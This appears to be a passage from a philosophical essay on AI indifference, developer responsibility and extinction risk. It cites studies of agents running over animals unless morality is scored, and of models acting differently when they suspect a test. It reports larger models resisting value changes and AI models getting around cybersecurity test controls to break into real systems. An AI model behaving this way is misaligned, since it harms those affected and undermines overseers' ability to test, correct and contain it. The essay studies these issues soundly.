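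In *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight*, Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues (2026) had ten models book outings for customers who never mentioned animals. An agent choosing at random would have avoided animal exploitation 65% of the time. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, avoided it 64.7% of the time, and GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 only 19%. The researchers had made the harmful outing the closest match to each request, so low scores partly reflect how closely the models followed the requests. Telling the models that they worked for a company that valued animals raised scores by 48 percentage points on average.

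*HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest measure of how much the models would give up to avoid hitting an animal. In this game, nine models drove tractors to harvest corn. When an animal blocked the way, the model could drive over it without penalty or go round it, which usually took two units of fuel out of about two hundred. The tractors had enough fuel to bring in the whole harvest without hitting anything. In one version, the instructions said that the drivers' score would depend partly on their morality, without defining it; the other version did not mention morality. Eight models gave usable results in both versions.

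| Model | Animals driven over when the instructions mentioned morality | When they did not |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.4% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.9% | 84.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.4% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.5% | 98.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | 5.4% | 91.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.7% | 100% |
| Mistral Small | 88.8% | 92.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 98.8% | 98.8% |

The models could steer around obstacles, and they almost never hit rocks, which damaged the tractor. When its instructions mentioned morality, Claude Haiku 4.5 reasoned that a pig is a living creature and that it was worth using two units of fuel to avoid it. The same model called the pig "just an obstacle" and drove on when the instructions left morality out.

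Most of these models resemble Lillehammer's man who notices his neighbour's sadness only if she asks or pays him. Their instructions made morality part of the score, so it is hard to say whether the models were responding to a request or a reward. About a fifth of the detours used no extra fuel, and some models still drove over the animal. Any steady concern for animals, however slight, would have made them take the detour in those cases, so whatever concern they had did not affect those decisions.

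Their good behaviour was also fragile. Removing four short points about how the tractor worked, none of which mentioned animals, lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate from 39% to about 4%. An AI in charge of a real farm or reservoir would have many pages of such instructions.

### Models that suspect a test

A model that spares the pig might care about pigs, or it might have guessed what the researchers were measuring. To find out, Brazilek and colleagues told two models that the tractor game was an evaluation. The share of animals that Claude Sonnet 5 drove over fell from 19% to 10%, while Claude Haiku 4.5 barely changed. When told that the treatment of animals would affect their score, both models drove over fewer than 1%, which shows that they could have spared nearly every animal from the start.

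A model that suspects it is being tested can also look worse than it is. In one run DeepSeek V3.1 reasoned that driving over an animal was acceptable because it was only a game. A model that thinks the pig is imaginary may not be showing indifference to pigs, just as a person who shoots a video game character is not showing indifference to human life. So if a model knows it is being tested, neither mercy nor cruelty is good evidence of what it would do outside the test. The problem is worse for a superintelligence, which would be better at spotting tests and might have more to gain by passing them.

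### Building in care or obedience

If care doesn't reliably appear by itself, developers could try to build it in. In 2025, the AI scientist Geoffrey Hinton proposed giving AI something like maternal instincts. He argued that trying to keep a much more intelligent being submissive would be hopeless. He knew of only one case in which a more intelligent being lets a less intelligent one control it, that of a mother with her baby.

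A parent's concern is strong enough to survive great sacrifice, unlike the faint concern Christiano describes. But parents normally feel it for their own children, and an AI might feel it for its copies instead of for us. Mothers also constantly overrule their babies, for good reasons that do not apply to adults. And Hinton offers an aim without a method for achieving it. Soares agrees that an AI that cared about people would be safe for them, but he thinks nobody knows how to make one.

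Mazeika and colleagues tried a modest version of building values into a model. They simulated a citizens' assembly using profiles from the United States census, then trained a model to share the assembly's preferences. The model's political bias fell, even on questions that were not in its training. This shows that training can change what a model chooses, but not that the new preferences would survive if the model became far more powerful.

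Other researchers would rather rely on obedience, or on *corrigibility*, an AI's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off. An obedient AI needs no theory of what is good for people, and its makers can fix their mistakes. But if an AI obeys without caring, only its orders keep it from doing harm. The reservoir AI was doing what its owners asked when it let the villagers die of thirst, and the tractor drivers broke no instruction by running over pigs. Mazeika and colleagues also found that larger models were less willing to accept changes to their values, at least in their stated choices.

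The constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 describes the character the company wants its AI, Claude, to have, and it combines the two approaches. Anthropic wants Claude to care about people, and it worries that a model trained only to conform would have no other ethical grounding if it stopped conforming. But because training might fail to produce good values, Anthropic also asks Claude, for now, to prioritize not undermining human oversight. The two aims can conflict. If the water company ordered such an AI to cut off the hill village, the AI could object and refuse to help, but it should not lock the engineers out of the control room.

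## The people who build the AI and the risk they impose

If the reservoir AI cannot have duties, it did not wrong the villagers who died of thirst. Their families would still want someone to answer for the deaths, and would probably start with the engineers who switched the AI on and the company that employed them. Some philosophers think that when a machine learns for itself, it may be unfair to blame even the engineers and the company.

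### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control. If a man burns down his house with an ordinary candle, he is responsible, but if the candle explodes, its manufacturer is. A machine that learns may fit neither case. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to traffic and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, so that he misses an important meeting. The lift learns by trial and error, so it can make such mistakes without being faulty. Its owner didn't tell it to do this, and its manufacturer couldn't have predicted it, because the lift had changed its own settings after installation. Matthias thinks it would be unjust to blame either of them, but doubts that society will give up machines like this.

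Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applies similar reasoning to war. He imagines a robot aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender, perhaps because it has calculated that guarding them would be too expensive. Its programmers may have warned the army that the aircraft could attack the wrong people. Sparrow thinks blaming them for a choice it learned to make would be like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do. The officer who sent the aircraft did not choose the target. Nobody can punish the aircraft, because it can't suffer. Sparrow compares it to a child soldier, who is too independent for his commander to control fully but too young to be responsible for what he does.

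Sparrow concludes that armies should not use such weapons. If nobody can be held responsible for killing the enemy, he says, we treat them "like vermin". On this view, people can show disregard for the victims just by sending out the machine, whatever the machine can care about.

Others think humans can fill the responsibility gap. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that the military chain of command already settles who is responsible. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person of high standing could sign a "blank check", accepting responsibility in advance for whatever the robots do. This would give the victims' families someone to hold to account, but it would not make that person guilty, just as a father who offers to go to prison for his son's theft does not become guilty of it.

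A better reply is that people can be to blame for using a machine even if they can't predict exactly what it will do, just as a zookeeper who lets a tiger into a playground is to blame even if he doesn't know which child it will attack. Matthias allows in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for *selling* an unpredictable lift without properly warning of the danger. The engineers at the water company knew that their AI had cut off whole villages in trials, so there is no responsibility gap in their case. Warning the company's directors would not have excused them, because the villagers were the ones in danger.

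A government that knew about the trials and let the company go ahead would also be to blame, but the engineers would be no less guilty. A gap in responsibility remains when a machine causes a kind of harm that nobody could reasonably have foreseen. If AI did kill everyone, developers who have publicly warned that it might could not claim that the harm was unforeseeable.

### Whether a company can be indifferent

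The villagers may blame the company itself, not just the people in it. Lillehammer allows that a company can be indifferent, but it is less obvious how a company could be indifferent if everyone who works there cares. Christian List and Philip Pettit's theory of group agents, in *Group Agency* (2011), helps explain how. Suppose three directors agree that they should hold back a new AI if it is dangerous and its safeguards are weak, and then vote on each question.

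| Director | Is the AI dangerous? | Are its safeguards weak? | Should we hold it back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

All three directors are consistent, and none of them wants to release a dangerous AI with weak safeguards. Yet when they settle each question by majority vote, the company believes the AI is dangerous and its safeguards are weak, and releases it anyway. List and Pettit conclude that a group can't stay consistent just by taking the majority view on every question. It must sometimes adopt a view that most of its members reject, so its attitudes are not simply the sum of theirs. They think such a group can be responsible in its own right, as List argues an AI could be.

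A company full of worried people might give their worries no weight, because its deadlines and bonuses depend only on sales. To find out whether those worries count, we have to ask what the company would sacrifice to protect people. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company has often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. Parekh (2026) reports two recent examples in *AI*: Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and it is delaying the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks.

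The delay is a sacrifice in a race this close, but it is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require. Anthropic's share price also rose about 8% in early trading on the news. Concern and self-interest could both explain the delay, so it is hard to tell which motivated it, as with the psychiatrist who is paid to attend to her patients' sadness.

### When imposing a risk wrongs someone

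Suppose a man loads one bullet into a ten-chamber revolver, spins the cylinder, holds the gun to a sleeping woman's head and pulls the trigger. The gun doesn't fire, and she never finds out. He hasn't harmed her, but nearly everyone would say he wronged her. On Fornaroli's account, he wronged her by giving her life too little weight. The legal philosopher John Oberdiek argues in *Imposing Risk* (2017) that risk also limits a person's freedom by taking away safe options.

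But drivers put pedestrians at risk every day, and most drivers wrong nobody. If they needed every pedestrian's permission, one person's refusal could stop all the traffic in the country. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson suggested in 2003 that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable if it is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. Pedestrians benefit from ambulances and deliveries, and many of them also drive, whereas the sleeping woman gets nothing from the man with the revolver.

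Advanced AI is harder to classify. It might cure a disease that would otherwise have killed a farmer in Chad. But he faces the same risk of extinction as an AI company's shareholders, who stand to make a fortune, and nobody has guaranteed him a share of the benefits. To treat him fairly, the company would have to do more than point out that he might gain.

No one has asked for his consent, either. A patient may reasonably agree to an operation with a 10% risk of death, but a surgeon who drugs her and operates without asking wrongs her even if she wakes up cured. Elected governments can accept some risks on their citizens' behalf, for example by approving a nuclear power station, but no government can do so for the whole world. Consent also requires honest information, and Amodei has said that "for too long the industry lied" about the risks of AI, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario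 Amodei*.

### A one-in-ten chance of killing everyone

Suppose a company can switch on an AI that has a 10% chance of killing all 8.3 billion people on Earth. If it doesn't kill them, it will cure so many diseases that everybody lives six years longer. The expected number of deaths is 830 million, roughly ten times as many as in the Second World War. But each person also has a 90% chance of gaining six years, or 5.4 years on average.

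| Person | Years left without the AI | Expected loss | Expected gain | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A woman of 75 | 12 | 1.2 years | 5.4 years | +4.2 years |
| A typical person | 40 | 4 years | 5.4 years | +1.4 years |
| A newborn baby | 75 | 7.5 years | 5.4 years | −2.1 years |

Someone who wanted only to maximise the expected years of life of people alive now would switch the AI on. The answer changes if future people count as well. If 100 billion more people would otherwise be born, a 10% risk of extinction means 10 billion fewer lives in expectation, although some philosophers deny that never being born is a loss to anyone.

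A contractualist like Scanlon would instead ask whether any single person could reasonably object. The baby, or someone speaking for it, could say that it should not have to lose two years so that older people can gain four. Adding up other people's gains doesn't answer this objection, because the baby doesn't receive them.

Some contractualists would go further and compare what people actually gain and lose, ignoring how likely each outcome was. A baby who died would lose 75 years, while nobody could gain more than six, so the risk would be unacceptable even if it were one in a million. This seems too strict, since it would also forbid building a long bridge if a worker might fall off it. A more reasonable view takes probability into account but still holds that each person has a claim not to be put in serious danger without good reason. Even the woman of 75, who can expect to gain, could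 complain that the company had made the choice for her.

In practice, the company could also wait and make the AI safer. About 60 million people die each year. If a working AI would save half of them, waiting a year would lead to 27 million more expected deaths (90% of 30 million), while each percentage point of extinction risk adds 83 million. So a year's delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk by more than about a third of a percentage point, for example from 10% to 9.6%. People who count expected lives and people who stress duties to individuals might therefore agree that the company should wait, unless a rival would use the time to build something worse.

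### The dispute of September 2026

Philosophers are not the only source for a figure of 10%. On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of research there and at its rival OpenAI. In seven posts on X, he accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not deeply taken in what was at stake. He thought people at Anthropic had, but believed they had to reach superintelligence first because nobody else would act responsibly. He called this a "hubristic gamble" that should not be launched from "a private company's Slack", a workplace messaging service.

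Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" he wrote, and he put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but said it did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that Hubinger considers the risk from existing models low and worries about more capable systems that could improve themselves.

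Hubinger's figure is a personal estimate, and nobody can check it the way an insurer checks the risk of fire. It also covers AI in general, not just Anthropic's. Stanciuc (2026) explains in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was real but inadequate given the pressure they were under. He did not accuse them of faking their concern.

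Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) notes that sceptics, who doubt the danger is so great, see the warnings partly as a way for the companies to make their products seem all-powerful. Coxon denied that his own warnings were a marketing stunt. If the sceptics are right, the companies may be guilty of dishonesty rather than of gambling with lives.

Others disagreed about what recent accidents showed. In July, OpenAI's models got around the controls on a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Anthropic's models also broke into real systems during tests. In *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, Hall quotes the security researcher Artem Dinaburg, who regards these as security incidents and thinks better security may be a more attainable first step. But Dinaburg declined to predict the future, so he is not really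 offering a rival estimate of the chance of extinction.

### The developers' defence

Four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay about the dangers of moving too fast that also makes the case for building AI. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure only a few years later, and Amodei himself survived a cancer that would have been untreatable fifty years ago. A fair account of the risk should include these benefits, because the deaths of people waiting for a cure matter as much as deaths caused by AI.

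Amodei also argues that the risk depends on how carefully people build AI, and he rejects the comparison to rolling "cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He hopes that Anthropic's published safety research and good example will make other companies more careful, and he says the company would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. His point that care affects the risk is a good objection to treating 10% as fixed, but even careful developers need to justify the risk that remains.

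The hardest argument to assess is that if careful companies stopped building AI, less careful ones or authoritarian governments would take the lead. In 1973, Bernard Williams imagined a similar choice faced by George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical weapons. George is offered a job making them and knows that if he refuses, a more enthusiastic man will take it. Williams thought it was a mistake to consider only which choice would lead to fewer weapons, because George would also have to spend his days doing what he thinks is wrong. But most people would admit that the number of weapons matters.

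Suppose the risk of extinction would be 12% without the careful company and 10% with it. The company would have lowered the risk by two percentage points, and it would be unfair to blame it for imposing the remaining ten. But if its success makes everyone else hurry, so that the risk rises to 13%, then by the same reasoning it is to blame for the extra point. Amodei admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Nobody knows which figures are closer to the truth, and a company's own guess deserves some suspicion. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race at the time and preparing to sell its shares to the public.

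The argument is also much stronger against one company stopping alone than against all of them slowing down together. Anthropic itself has said that a pause by a single company "would change who the front-runner is" (quoted in Downes, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). Any company that relies on this defence should therefore be trying hard to reach an agreement to slow down together.

The companies are making some effort to reduce the risk. Amodei called for AI companies in democracies to agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, and for governments to seek a wider agreement with authoritarian states. He also promised to give independent evaluators the kind of access that employees have. *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed about slowing down and promised to admit evaluators too. Such evaluators matter because,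 although Anthropic's own safety reports run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit", as Amodei says in a passage quoted in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026).

Coxon was optimistic about agreements between American companies, but thought preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable. Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable.

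### Which charge fits

Nobody in this dispute accuses the developers of malice, and there is no evidence of it. If AI caused human extinction, they and their families would die too.

Strict indifference doesn't describe Hubinger or Amodei well either. Someone who gave human lives no weight would have little reason to publish an alarming estimate about his own employer's work or to ask for laws that would slow his company down. Strict indifference might describe some of their colleagues, investors or competitors, or a company whose decisions ignored its employees' fears. A more plausible complaint is that the developers give other people's lives some weight but not enough, which Arpaly would still call moral indifference.

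The most serious charge is recklessness, which means knowingly taking an unjustified risk. People who share Hubinger's view can't say they didn't know about the risk. Those at OpenAI who, in Coxon's words, "have not deeply internalized" the stakes may be closer to negligence. Critics can quote Amodei, who writes in one essay that building AI too fast is "reckless" and that AI has been advancing drastically faster since the summer, partly because AI is helping to build AI, including at Anthropic. He doesn't conclude that anyone has been reckless.

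The developers can reply that the risk is justified, but the strength of that reply depends on their alternatives. A developer who believed the risk was 10%, could lower it by waiting, and went ahead to beat a competitor to market would be reckless even if judged only by the expected number of lives saved and lost. A developer who would gladly wait if the others did, and who worked hard to make that happen, has a much better defence. But that developer would still be exposing billions of people to a danger they had not accepted, and would owe them at least the truth about it and a say in the decision through their governments.

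A company would need to justify the risk of every new model, even if each step were fairly safe. If a 10% risk were spread evenly over twenty new models, each would carry a risk of about half a percent, which its makers might honestly describe as low. But half a percent of 8.3 billion people is more than 40 million.
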